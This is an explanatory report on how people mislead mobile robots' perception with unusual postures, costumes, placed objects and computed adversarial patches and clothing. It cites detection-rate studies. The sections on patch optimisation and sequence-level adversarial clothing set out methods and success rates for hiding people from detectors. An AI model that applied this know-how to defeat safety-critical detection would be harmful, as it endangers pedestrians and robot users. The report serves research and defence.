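# How staged human behaviour and placed objects mislead mobile robots

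## How a mobile robot sees and decides, and where it can be misled

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through shared space under the control of its own software. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones are the common kinds, and household robots and some military machines raise the same problems. A robot's perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects, positions and free space, and its planning software uses that list to choose a path and a speed. Anyone who can change what the sensors pick up can therefore change how the robot moves without access to its code.

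Methods of misleading robots range from crude to highly technical. US Marines slipped past an experimental people detector by hiding under a cardboard box, protesters have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, and researchers have computed patterns that, once printed, stop a detector from reporting a road sign. Most of the research concerns cars. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 9,748 papers to 21 that presented attacks on a vehicle's learned models and also reported what the whole vehicle did. Eighteen of these dealt with cars and three with drones. The search terms also covered delivery vehicles, but no papers on them made the final list, so much of what people believe about pavement robots is extrapolated from cars.

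### From the sensors to the wheels

As a delivery robot approaches a person standing beside a large cardboard box on the pavement, its sensors register the pair in different ways. A camera records colour and texture, so the robot can use it to read signs and tell a coat from a wall, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The person and the box appear in that cloud as two shapes at known distances, and anything printed on the box is mostly lost. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It gives a coarser outline, but it tracks distance, speed and size even in poor weather, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo Begins Fully Autonomous Operations with Sixth Generation Driver*.

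Designers disagree about how many of these sensors a robot needs. The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views on its sixth-generation vehicle. Tesla deliberately leaves out lidar and radar and relies on cameras (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025, *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*). By Waymo's own account (2021), having several kinds of sensor is useful because when a camera detects a stop sign, lidar can help settle whether the sign is only a reflection in a shop window. Lidar can confirm that a flat, solid object stands at the roadside, but it is poor at detecting whether somebody has altered the printing. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the published attacks were spread fairly evenly between vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor and vehicles that use one.

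Detection comes next, and it works on one frame at a time. For the pavement scene, a detector might output one rectangle labelled "pedestrian" and another for the box, if boxes are among the categories it learned. If they are not, information about the box can still reach the planner by another route. *Perception component design*, a document for the widely available open-source driving system Autoware, has perception pass on recognised objects, raw obstacles and an occupancy grid, which maps the patches of ground that are taken. A person who climbs inside the box may therefore lose the label "pedestrian" but remain in the grid as an obstacle. The robot would then steer around the box without allowing for the chance that the person inside gets up and walks.

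A tracker links the detections from frame to frame. In Autoware's *Reference implementation*, it gives each object an identity, estimates its velocity, and keeps tracking it when a detector briefly loses it. Prediction then extends each track into the future, forecasting that the box will stay put and that the person may step across the robot's path. The planner uses the map, the objects and these forecasts to choose a trajectory and a speed, perhaps slowing down and passing wide. Control turns these into throttle, brake and steering commands.

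People can exploit each stage differently. A printed pattern can interfere with detection. If someone feints a step towards the kerb, the robot detects and tracks them correctly but makes a wrong forecast. If someone stands in the way, the robot waits because every stage has worked correctly. Researchers have concentrated on the early stages. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of driving software and found that more than 86% targeted perception and none studied prediction or planning. The later taxonomy included only one attack on those two stages. Staged behaviour, meaning movement, posture or gesture that someone performs to mislead or halt a robot, often acts on these neglected stages.

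Errors spread from one module to the next. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain for robots in general and notes that its modules rarely pass on their uncertainty. A detector may score "pedestrian" barely above "pole" but send the planner only the label "pedestrian". When the robot then moves, it changes what its cameras record next, which can compound the mistake. *AD²* (2026) studies this feedback loop and criticises most earlier work for testing one module in isolation.

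Some developers are moving away from this sequence of separate stages. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry used modular designs and kept end-to-end models for demonstrations. In an end-to-end model, one network maps sensor input directly to driving commands. In 2025, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues described an industry trend towards end-to-end designs. A similar design for household and warehouse robots is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. These systems still have to detect, predict and choose in some sense, but they don't produce an intermediate list of objects that an engineer can inspect.

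### Attacks, tricks and accidents

A physical attack is a deliberate change to the scene, intended to cause a wrong output or action in the robot. Judging how serious an attack is requires knowing the attacker's goal, what they know about the software and how much of the scene they can reach. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that attack success rates are meaningful only under a stated threat model and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared. For example, a 90% success rate for an attacker who has a copy of the network is little guide to the rate for someone who has only a roll of tape.

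Shen and colleagues sort the attack goals in the driving literature into categories that include collisions, traffic violations and what they call mobility degradation, where a false obstacle or a false red light leaves the vehicle stuck. This last goal is more generally called denial of service, which means keeping a robot from doing its job, here by making it stop or wait without need. A stranded car also blocks the people behind it.

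Attackers' knowledge of the target system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, and can calculate which change to an image will alter the output most. A black-box attacker has at most the model's inputs and outputs. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review assumed white-box knowledge, and only 9.3% were black-box. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues add that an attacker can know the vision model thoroughly but nothing about the rest of the vehicle. This combination was the most common in their sample, but they doubt it is realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Attackers usually use a substitute, computing the pattern on a public model and hoping it also works on the closed commercial product.

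*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes physical attacks, which intervene before the camera forms an image, from digital ones, which alter the pixels afterwards. Physical attackers have much less control, because distance, viewing angle and light all distort a pattern before it reaches the lens. People will also usually notice a pattern bold enough for the camera to capture. But physical attacks require little access, and being on the same pavement as the robot may be enough. A sticker, unlike a gesture, also keeps working after the attacker has left.

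Mobile robots can be misled by computed patterns or by improvised tricks. A computed pattern is a printed design that an optimisation program has repeatedly adjusted against a vision model until the model's output changes. The standard example is the adversarial patch. The program usually simulates many distances, angles and lighting conditions so that the print still works under them. An improvised trick involves no computation. A costume, a crawl or an object in an unlikely place can work because it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, or because the planner is designed to be cautious about anything in its way. The trickster needs an opportunity and perhaps a few tries, but no copy of the model.

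Accidents can produce the same sensor readings as deliberate deception, as the stop sign in the shop window does. Ma and colleagues also point to fatal failures in automated driving after perception misclassified pedestrians or missed obstacles in rare light or weather. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) draws the boundary at intent, which a camera cannot record. A robot that copes with a cone a protester has moved will probably cope with one the wind has moved. Intent does matter for estimating risk, because a person who finds a trick that works can repeat it every evening and post the video, while odd reflections occur only as often as conditions in the city produce them.

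### Four ways it goes wrong

Whatever the cause, the robot may miss something real, report something absent, or misread something it has correctly located. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise attacks that produced the first two errors. In one, a car's camera and lidar both failed to detect a 3D-printed traffic cone, and the car ran into it. In another, the car mistook a small printed object on the road for a vehicle and changed lane or stopped. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the third error, in which a commercial car's sign recognition system consistently misread altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions.

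A robot may also halt without need, as drones did in a study from the same taxonomy when patches in their surroundings caused them to detect objects that were not there. Missing, inventing and misreading are errors of perception, while halting is an action of the whole machine. A halt can follow from a perception error, as it did with the drones, or from accurate perception, as when a robotaxi stops because it detects a real cone placed on it.

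One event may therefore belong in two groups, so it helps to record both what the perception system detected and what the robot did. To a vision researcher, a phantom pedestrian is the same failure whether the planner ignores it or makes an emergency stop, but the stop can endanger the driver behind.

### When a fooled model means a fooled robot

An attack succeeds at the model level if the vision model gives a wrong output on an image or frame, and at the system level if the whole robot acts wrongly, for example by stopping or colliding. Research papers often don't distinguish clearly between the two, and much of the public alarm about doctored road signs comes from this confusion.

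Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stop-sign attacks that fool an object detector also make a car run the stop line. They took five pairings of a published attack with a detector, printed the signs and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each range of distances, then fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. Against the detectors alone, the attacks had success rates of up to 71.2%, with an average of about 45%, but the simulated car did not run the stop line in any trial at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

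The distance at which the attacks worked explains this result. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car had to brake. Failures closer to the sign came too late to matter. But when the same team redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and camera position, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

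Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models and saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. They attribute much of the gap to a design they found to be common in commercial cars, in which the car stores a detected sign's type and location until it has driven past. An attacker hiding a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker planting a false sign needs to succeed only once.

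A memory that helps a robot avoid missing real objects also makes it more likely to register objects that are not there. If a car remembers any sign it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work every time the car looks, while an attack that plants a false one needs to work only once. If the car takes *n* independent looks and an attack works on each with probability *p*, hiding succeeds with probability *pⁿ* and planting with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With ten looks, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of looks keeps it hidden throughout in only about 35% of approaches, while one that plants a false sign on 10% of looks gets it into memory in about 65%. Real video frames resemble their neighbours, so the looks are not independent and the true gap will differ, but for the same *p*, planting will still succeed more often than hiding.

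Even so, for a long time most studies did not test whole systems. In the 2022 review, only 25.4% of the papers included such a test, and for camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still argues for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. These counts also don't capture attacks that defeat the whole system without fooling any of its components. A crowd that surrounds a delivery robot stops it even though every model on board reports the scene correctly, so a benchmark that scores only the vision model would record no attack.

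### Where staged scenes end

Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the driving environment from attacks that exploit some property of the sensor to inject false measurements. Injection attacks include firing a laser into a lidar, disturbing a camera's stabiliser with sound waves, and using radio signals to imitate a radar echo or a navigation satellite. They require special equipment and different defences, and they are outside the scope of this report. Malicious software and tampering with training data are also outside its scope, even when the tampering plants a hidden response that a roadside billboard later triggers.

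Not all surveys separate staged scenes from interference with the sensor. Wei and colleagues count lasers and films over the lens as physical attacks, so their totals cover more than staged scenes. A projector can be used for either. An image projected onto a road is part of the scene, and a passer-by could see it too, but a beam aimed into the lens is an injected signal.

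## People the robot does not recognise as people

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story of people getting past a robot's detector in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. It comes from Squad X, a programme by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to give infantry squads autonomous machines and better sensing. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, they played a game. Business Insider reports that the Marines put the device in the centre of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it undetected.

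Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that all eight Marines evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The article doesn't describe how the other three did it. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, who was running Squad X when DARPA (2019) described a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. It is unclear whether the events in the story took place there, and Futurism notes that their date is also uncertain.

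The episode is weak evidence. Root told Scharre about it, Scharre put it in a book, and Business Insider worked from excerpts that a journalist had posted on Twitter. No detection data accompanied the story. The reports also differ on what the device was. Task & Purpose calls it a security camera in its headline but a robot and a sensor in its text, while WashU, in a profile of Scharre, calls it an AI sensor. DARPA's official programme page, *Squad X*, mentions autonomous prototypes equipped with new sensing tools, which would fit either description.

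A bigger problem is that there is no figure for how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to the tricks and how much to a detector that was working badly. The sample is also small. Even if the eight approaches were independent, eight misses would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate of up to about 31% for such people. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023.

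If Root's account is right, the tricks took little effort, though the Marines had supplied the training data and so knew what was in it, which a prankster on the street would not. Scharre's explanation is that the engineers had trained the system on people walking, not on somersaults or boxes. Researchers have since tested that kind of explanation by changing a figure's posture while keeping the rest of the scene fixed.

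### How a detector loses someone

To train a detector, annotators draw boxes around the people in a large set of images, and a program adjusts the network until its boxes match theirs. The network comes to rely on whatever separated people from background in those images, often an upright outline with the head, shoulders and legs in their usual places. About 85% of the people in COCO, a public image collection widely used for training, are upright, according to *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025).

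On the robot, the network proposes many candidate regions in each frame and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops every candidate below a chosen threshold. A kneeling man might score 0.3 where the same man standing would score 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the kneeling man, and the tracker would receive no record that he was nearly detected. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would keep him, but the robot would also mistake more lamp posts and hanging coats for people and brake for them.

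Whether a detector misses a person can depend more on its detection threshold than on the trick used. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed from a car in 31 European cities. The table shows the share of pedestrians that four of the detectors missed at each threshold. YOLOv12 is a general-purpose detector, tested in small (S) and large (X) versions, while the version of Cascade R-CNN used is specialised for pedestrians. The last column shows how much higher each detector's miss rate was, in percentage points, for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking stance.

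| Detector | Missed at 0 | Missed at 0.25 | Missed at 0.5 | Missed at 0.75 | Extra misses, legs together, at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% | 12.6 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% | 15.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on pedestrians | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% | 6.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% | 2.9 |

The first column makes every detector look better than it is, because a threshold of 0 keeps even random guesses. In the other columns, the same small YOLO model misses a fifth or three fifths of pedestrians, depending on the threshold. A report that some costume or posture makes a person "invisible" therefore means little unless it gives the threshold.

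### Kneeling, bending and standing still

Research on unusual poses started with objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items at random positions and rotations. The image classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the renders correctly in ordinary views. Over the full range of positions and rotations, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time, and a turn of 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause an error. About three quarters of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images.

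These figures don't predict what happens on a street, because the experiment contained no people and its randomly rotated objects included fire engines on their roofs and buses right up against the lens. The classifier's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. If a detector with a similar pattern discarded labels below a confidence threshold, it would give no label in many cases where it would otherwise give a wrong one.

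Humans make similar errors if they get only a glimpse. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), subjects recognised 69.8% of oddly posed objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with no time limit. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that a feed-forward network takes the same time to process every image. A human sentry can spend minutes studying a box that is moving slowly across a traffic circle.

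The most direct measurement of how often robots miss people comes from Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula's *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026). They work at a company whose robots move among crews building solar farms. They rendered 200 scenes of standing human figures, then rendered the scenes again with the same figures in poses taken from site images, such as kneeling and deep bending. Their detector found 54.6% of the standing figures, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the posed ones.

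Part of that drop could come from size, since a crouching person fills less of the image. The team checked this on 130 figures that were clear of each other and of the image edge. The gap was 29 points at the original scale, 18 when they shrank the standing figures to match the posed ones, and 25 when they enlarged the posed ones instead, so posture matters beyond its effect on height. But the detector was small, its makers had fine-tuned it on only 200 images, and it missed nearly half the standing people. Swapping one set of computer-generated humans for another also changed its results by about 17 points, as much as the change of posture did.

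The same study found one reason why training data lack such postures. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only 84 of the 3,762 examples that the company's automatic pipeline kept. The pipeline discards a person when its estimate of their joints is uncertain, and joints are harder to estimate when the body is folded. In all four alternative checks, these workers passed the filter at between a quarter and two thirds of the rate of everyone else, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that none of the checks is fully reliable. Even if a company filmed kneeling workers for months, the pipeline could still discard many of them before training.

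Ordinary posture also affects detection. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the average miss rate across their eight detectors was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together, who are often standing still, than for people in a walking stance. Detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the car. This is a problem because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. Both gaps remained among pedestrians who appeared larger in the image, usually because they were nearer.

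### Disguises, loads and wheelchairs

Unusual clothing on an upright person fools detectors less than an unusual shape does. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect on person detectors from any angle, unlike the paper's computed patterns. The fir tree therefore probably worked because it broke up the Marine's outline, and its colour mattered little.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a lower-body joint raised detectors' miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Legs are commonly hidden when a pedestrian is behind a parked car. Detectors did better on people with bent elbows, who are often holding a phone, carrying a bag or pushing a cart, so carrying something doesn't in itself make a person harder to detect. A load large enough to cover the legs probably would, but the study didn't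 measure large loads separately.

Robots' ability to recognise people in costumes has been publicised more than it has been measured. In 2015, Google's self-driving car team had parents walk children in Halloween costumes past its parked cars to widen the range of examples, according to Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars are more cautious around kids* (2015). Waymo (2019), the company that grew out of the project, said that when its cars met a group of people dancing in inflatable dinosaur suits, the system recognised that something was strange. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither gives a detection rate.

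Wheelchair users can be among the easiest people to detect once a model is suitably trained. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and trained seven detectors on the images. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people, mislabels them or misplaces the boxes around them. The best detector overall reached 72.2% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1% for pedestrians without aids and 8.8% for people with canes. Many of the errors with cane users came from labelling them as pedestrians without aids, which matters less because a robot should give way to both.

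The actors were graduate students using three wheelchairs in one car park, under a camera on a four-metre pole. Real wheelchairs vary much more, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) describes them as "not a visually uniform object class". The results also don't show how a detector without this special training would perform, which matters to a wheelchair user meeting an unfamiliar delivery robot.

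### Larger models, more data and other sensors

Making the model larger doesn't close the gap. In the table above, the large YOLOv12 misses fewer pedestrians than the small one, but the gap between people standing with their legs together and other pedestrians is wider. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have much broader training but also lose accuracy on unusual images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7% on ordinary images and 58.9% on the hardest unusual ones. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the hard images from 57.0% to 68.9%, but lowered it on milder ones from 77.3% to 68.6%. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the test images showed general objects rather than people in disguise.

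Wider training data help more, within limits. Further training on pedestrians roughly halved the small YOLO's penalty for pedestrians with their legs together, although it slightly raised the overall miss rate at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. *ORIC* (2025) reports that vision-language models struggle with objects in unexpected surroundings and improve after training on such cases. But when Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on strange poses of their 30 objects, it did not generalise well to other objects of the same classes. Developers can add known cases such as kneeling workers and wheelchairs to the data, but they add unforeseen ones, such as somersaulting Marines, only after someone has tried them.

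Another approach is to detect clothing rather than shape. Ono, of Fujifilm, built a camera that classifies each pixel as clothing or not from the way common fibres reflect four bands of light. In a simulated search-and-rescue scene, it reached an average precision of 93.5%, against 53.8% for the best conventional detector. In a basic outdoor test, it recognised 71 of 84 garments. The camera needs a reference photograph of a white plate before each scene, and Ono presents it as a complement to ordinary detectors. It would not detect a person hidden by the cardboard box, because no clothing is visible.

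Published tests of lidar or motion detection on people who crawl or hide under boxes are hard to find, so the case for either method rests on how it works. Lidar would detect the box, but software that classifies shapes in a point cloud also learns from examples, so it could fail to recognise a curled-up or covered person for the same reason a camera model does. Motion detection compares successive frames to find what has changed, so it would pick out a box crossing a traffic circle. This is easiest with a fixed camera, because the whole image shifts when a robot moves. Outdoors, wind also moves empty boxes, so movement alone would not show that someone is inside.

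### An obstacle without a label

How much a missing label matters depends on what the machine is for. The Squad X system was meant to report people, so losing the label was a complete failure even if the box was in plain view. A delivery robot mainly has to avoid hitting things, so an entry in its occupancy grid may be enough to prevent a collision, but the robot may pass a crouching child as closely and as fast as it would pass a suitcase.

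Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, on three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. Each car approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h in the dark or under modest street lighting. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips placed to highlight body movement. According to Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, two of the cars, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5, hit the mannequin in 84% and 88% of runs respectively, and neither slowed at all for the reflective strips. The Honda also hit the mannequin every time it wore the reflective jacket, according to Streetsblog (2025).

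Nobody was trying to deceive these cars, and the clothes were the kind people wear for safety. Reflective material doesn't explain all the collisions, because the Honda also hit the mannequin in about two thirds of the runs with plain black or white clothing, assuming equal numbers of runs per outfit. The crash counts don't reveal whether the sensors missed the mannequin or the software detected something but did not brake. Designers have a reason to require a confident detection before braking, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In a system built that way, a person the car doesn't recognise as a person is not treated as an obstacle either. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the mannequin in all but one trial, so the clothing and the dark did not make the failures unavoidable.

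## Printed patterns on clothing and objects

Unlike the dark clothes and reflective strips in those braking tests, an adversarial patch is designed to defeat a camera. It can be printed on a shirt, a poster or a sticker. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes a trilemma for anyone who makes one: the pattern has to work, keep working as conditions change, and avoid attracting human attention. Most of the progress since then has been in keeping patches working as conditions change.

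### How a program computes a patch

To compute a patch, a program adjusts the picture and leaves the detector's network unchanged. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a patch meant to make a detector report a stop sign.

The program starts with a plain grey patch or an ordinary picture and pastes it into a street scene. It randomly changes the patch's size, position and angle, distorts it a little, and runs the detector on the result. The detector might report a pedestrian and no stop sign. The attacker wants it to report a stop sign at the patch's location with the highest possible confidence, so the program calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the output is from that goal. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a slight change in each pixel of the patch would affect the loss, and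 changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps with another street scene and new random changes.

Without the random changes, the program would tune the patch to the exact pixel values of a few photographs, and those values would never recur once the print was on a moving body. The objective that includes them is called expectation over transformation:

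*p̂* = arg max over *p* of E[ P(*y* | A(*x*, *t*, *p*)) ], with *x* drawn from *X* and *t* drawn from *T*

Here *p* is a candidate patch, represented by the colours of all its pixels, and *p̂* is the finished patch. *X* is the set of training images, and *x* is one of them. *T* is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and *t* is one combination of them, such as a size, angle and brightness. A is the pasting step, so A(*x*, *t*, *p*) is the street scene with the transformed patch in it. *y* is the output the attacker wants, and P is the probability the model gives to *y* for the patched image. E, the expectation, is the average over all the random draws, and "arg max" selects the patch with the highest average.

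Suppose one patch produces the wanted output with probability 0.9 from the front and 0.1 from the side, while another produces it with probability 0.6 from both. If the two views are equally common, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the program chooses the second patch. The program can't try every combination of image and condition, so it estimates the average from a random sample in each round.

To hide a person, the program instead lowers the detector's confidence in whichever box fits the wearer best. The choice of *T* has a large effect. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns to hide people from a drone's camera, varying the viewing angle, the light and the apparent size of the figure during training. Their pattern hid the wearer in 93.0% of digital tests, but in only 59.0% when they trained it without varying the size.

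An attacker who wants the patch to look harmless can add a penalty to the loss. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use *L* + *k* × ‖patch − disguise‖, where *L* is the ordinary loss and the second term measures how much the patch differs from a chosen picture. A larger *k* keeps the patch closer to the picture, but limits the changes the program can make to fool the detector.

### Computing on one model, attacking another

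Working backwards through a network requires its parameters, which makers of commercial robots rarely publish, so an attacker has to compute the patch on a public substitute that may differ from the robot's network. The patch can still work on the robot because models trained for the same task often rely on similar features, but the success rate varies greatly.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns on five detectors and tested each pattern on the other four. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 made YOLOv2 miss the wearer in 87% of images. Patterns from the three YOLO models worked much less often against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, causing misses in 4% to 30% of images. Patterns computed on D-DETR, a detector with a transformer architecture, made YOLO models miss the wearer in about 74% of images, while YOLO patterns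 caused D-DETR to miss the wearer in 16% to 62%.

A pattern that hides people from one version of YOLO may not hide them from another. Huang and colleagues also tried their YOLOv2 pattern on small versions of newer YOLO models. YOLOv8 still detected 64% of the wearers, and YOLOv12 detected 92%. In digital tests by Yan and colleagues, a pattern computed on YOLOv8 hid the wearer from that model in 67% of cases but from YOLOv9 in only 14%.

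These differences make patches unreliable for an attacker who cannot test them on the target. They also prevent a robot's maker from inferring much from a failed attack, since a pattern developed on a different substitute might have worked. A software update could break a working patch or make the robot vulnerable to one that previously failed.

### From T-shirts to whole walks

Clothing attacks on person detectors developed from flat printed patches, which Thys and colleagues demonstrated in 2019. Cloth is harder to use because it folds and stretches. In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced the adversarial T-shirt, warping its pattern during training to imitate a moving body. In 2022, AdvTexture covered the whole garment with the pattern so that a camera would see some of it from any direction.

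Huang and colleagues retested these older designs in simulation. The 2020 T-shirt pattern made YOLOv2 miss the wearer in 50% of images, compared with 17% for a plain white patch. It had almost no effect on the small version of YOLOv8, which still found 96% of the wearers.

Even the better designs worked less well when the wearer moved. In physical trials by the same team, YOLOv5 detected a person in AdvTexture clothing in 8% of frames when they were standing, 53% when they walked and 61% when they swung their arms. Moving limbs cover parts of the print and also give the detector an undisguised human shape.

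Recent methods therefore optimise the pattern over an entire walk. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, animate a walking figure, simulate how a shirt and trousers hang and swing on it, and add up the detector's confidence over all the frames:

*L*seq = Σ *wₜ* *L*(*xₜ*), with *wₜ* = exp(*γL*(*xₜ*)) / Σ exp(*γL*(*xₖ*))

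*L*(*xₜ*) is the detector's confidence in the person in frame *t*, and *wₜ* is the weight of that frame. Frames where the detector still finds the person get more weight, so the program concentrates on them. The positive number *γ* controls how strongly the weights favour these frames. If *γ* is 2 and there are only two frames, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight.

The team had the clothes made, including a hat, and filmed 200 clips indoors and outdoors. They also made versions that left out some parts of the method. The table shows how often YOLOv3 missed the wearer in single frames and how often it missed them for an entire clip.

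| Version of the clothing | Frames missed | Clips missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| No training on whole walks | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No simulation of moving cloth | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Training on whole walks raised the share of missed frames by about a fifth and the share of missed clips more than ninefold. The clothes also transferred better than most. Four other detectors missed between 63% and 84% of frames.

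The viewing angle may account for part of this success. The team designed the clothes for cameras looking steeply downwards, and their main comparison gives no figures for ordinary clothing filmed from the same positions. In their digital tests, the weakest rival pattern hid the wearer in 7.3% of frames when the camera was 40 degrees above the horizontal and in 52.5% at 70 degrees, so the steeper view itself probably helped hide the wearer. A delivery robot's camera sees pedestrians from roughly waist height and would not have this steep view.

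AdvSerial also targets elevated cameras, which Huang and colleagues mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. In real images, its clothing made YOLOv5 miss the wearer in 392 of 525 cases, or 74.8%, and lowered the detector's average confidence from 84.3% to 39.4%. The team computed the pattern on the same model they tested, the smallest version of YOLOv5, so the miss rate applies to an attacker who has a copy of the detector. In the posture trials, YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 9% of frames when they stood still, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked. It detected them every time in ordinary clothes.

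A printed pattern may not fool an infrared camera, because ink can change a garment's colours without changing its heat. However, in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a garment that works against both visible and infrared detectors, with a success rate above 80% in physical tests. They present it as protection for people who don't want cameras to follow them, while Huang and colleagues treat similar clothing as a threat to infrastructure.

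Yan and colleagues came closest to testing clothing against a mobile robot by filming a person in their printed shirt and trousers from a flying drone. They report that the pattern kept working as the person moved and the distance changed. But they ran the detectors on the recorded video, so the drone did not act on the detectors' output.

### Why a fooled frame seldom fools a tracker

A robot that tracks people from frame to frame can tolerate many missed detections. If its camera delivers ten frames a second and its tracker keeps a lost person's track for three seconds, the usual upper limit according to Wang and colleagues' study of commercial cars, the track is dropped only after the detector misses the person in 30 consecutive frames. If the detector misses them in 75% of frames, about the AdvSerial rate, and each frame is independent of the others, the probability that it misses them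 throughout any particular run of 30 frames is 0.75³⁰, or 0.018%, which is about one run in 5,600.

Neighbouring frames are not independent. A person who has turned their back usually stays that way for a second or more, and a pattern that worked a tenth of a second ago is probably still at a favourable angle. If *q* is the probability that the detector misses the first frame, and *r* is the probability that it misses the next frame after missing the current one, the probability of 30 misses in a row is *q* × *r*²⁹. When *r* is 0.98, a run of misses lasts 50 frames on average.

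| Frames missed overall (*q*) | 30 misses in a row, independent frames | 30 misses in a row, *r* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a billion | 28% |
| 75% | 0.018% | 42% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 50% |

A patch that fools a robot's detector in half the frames, with errors that persist from one frame to the next, is more dangerous than a patch that fools it more often but in randomly scattered frames. Most papers on patches report a success rate per frame, which does not show how the errors are distributed over time.

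The physical trials by Zhou and colleagues suggest that real detection errors persist across frames. The detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames. If those errors were independent, it would miss the wearer throughout only about 1% of 30-frame clips and an even smaller share of longer clips, but the measured share was 39.6%. Some of that difference comes from variation between clips, since an angle that favours the pattern can last for a whole recording. In the other clips, the detector must have found the wearer in about 23% of frames, which would often be enough to maintain a track.

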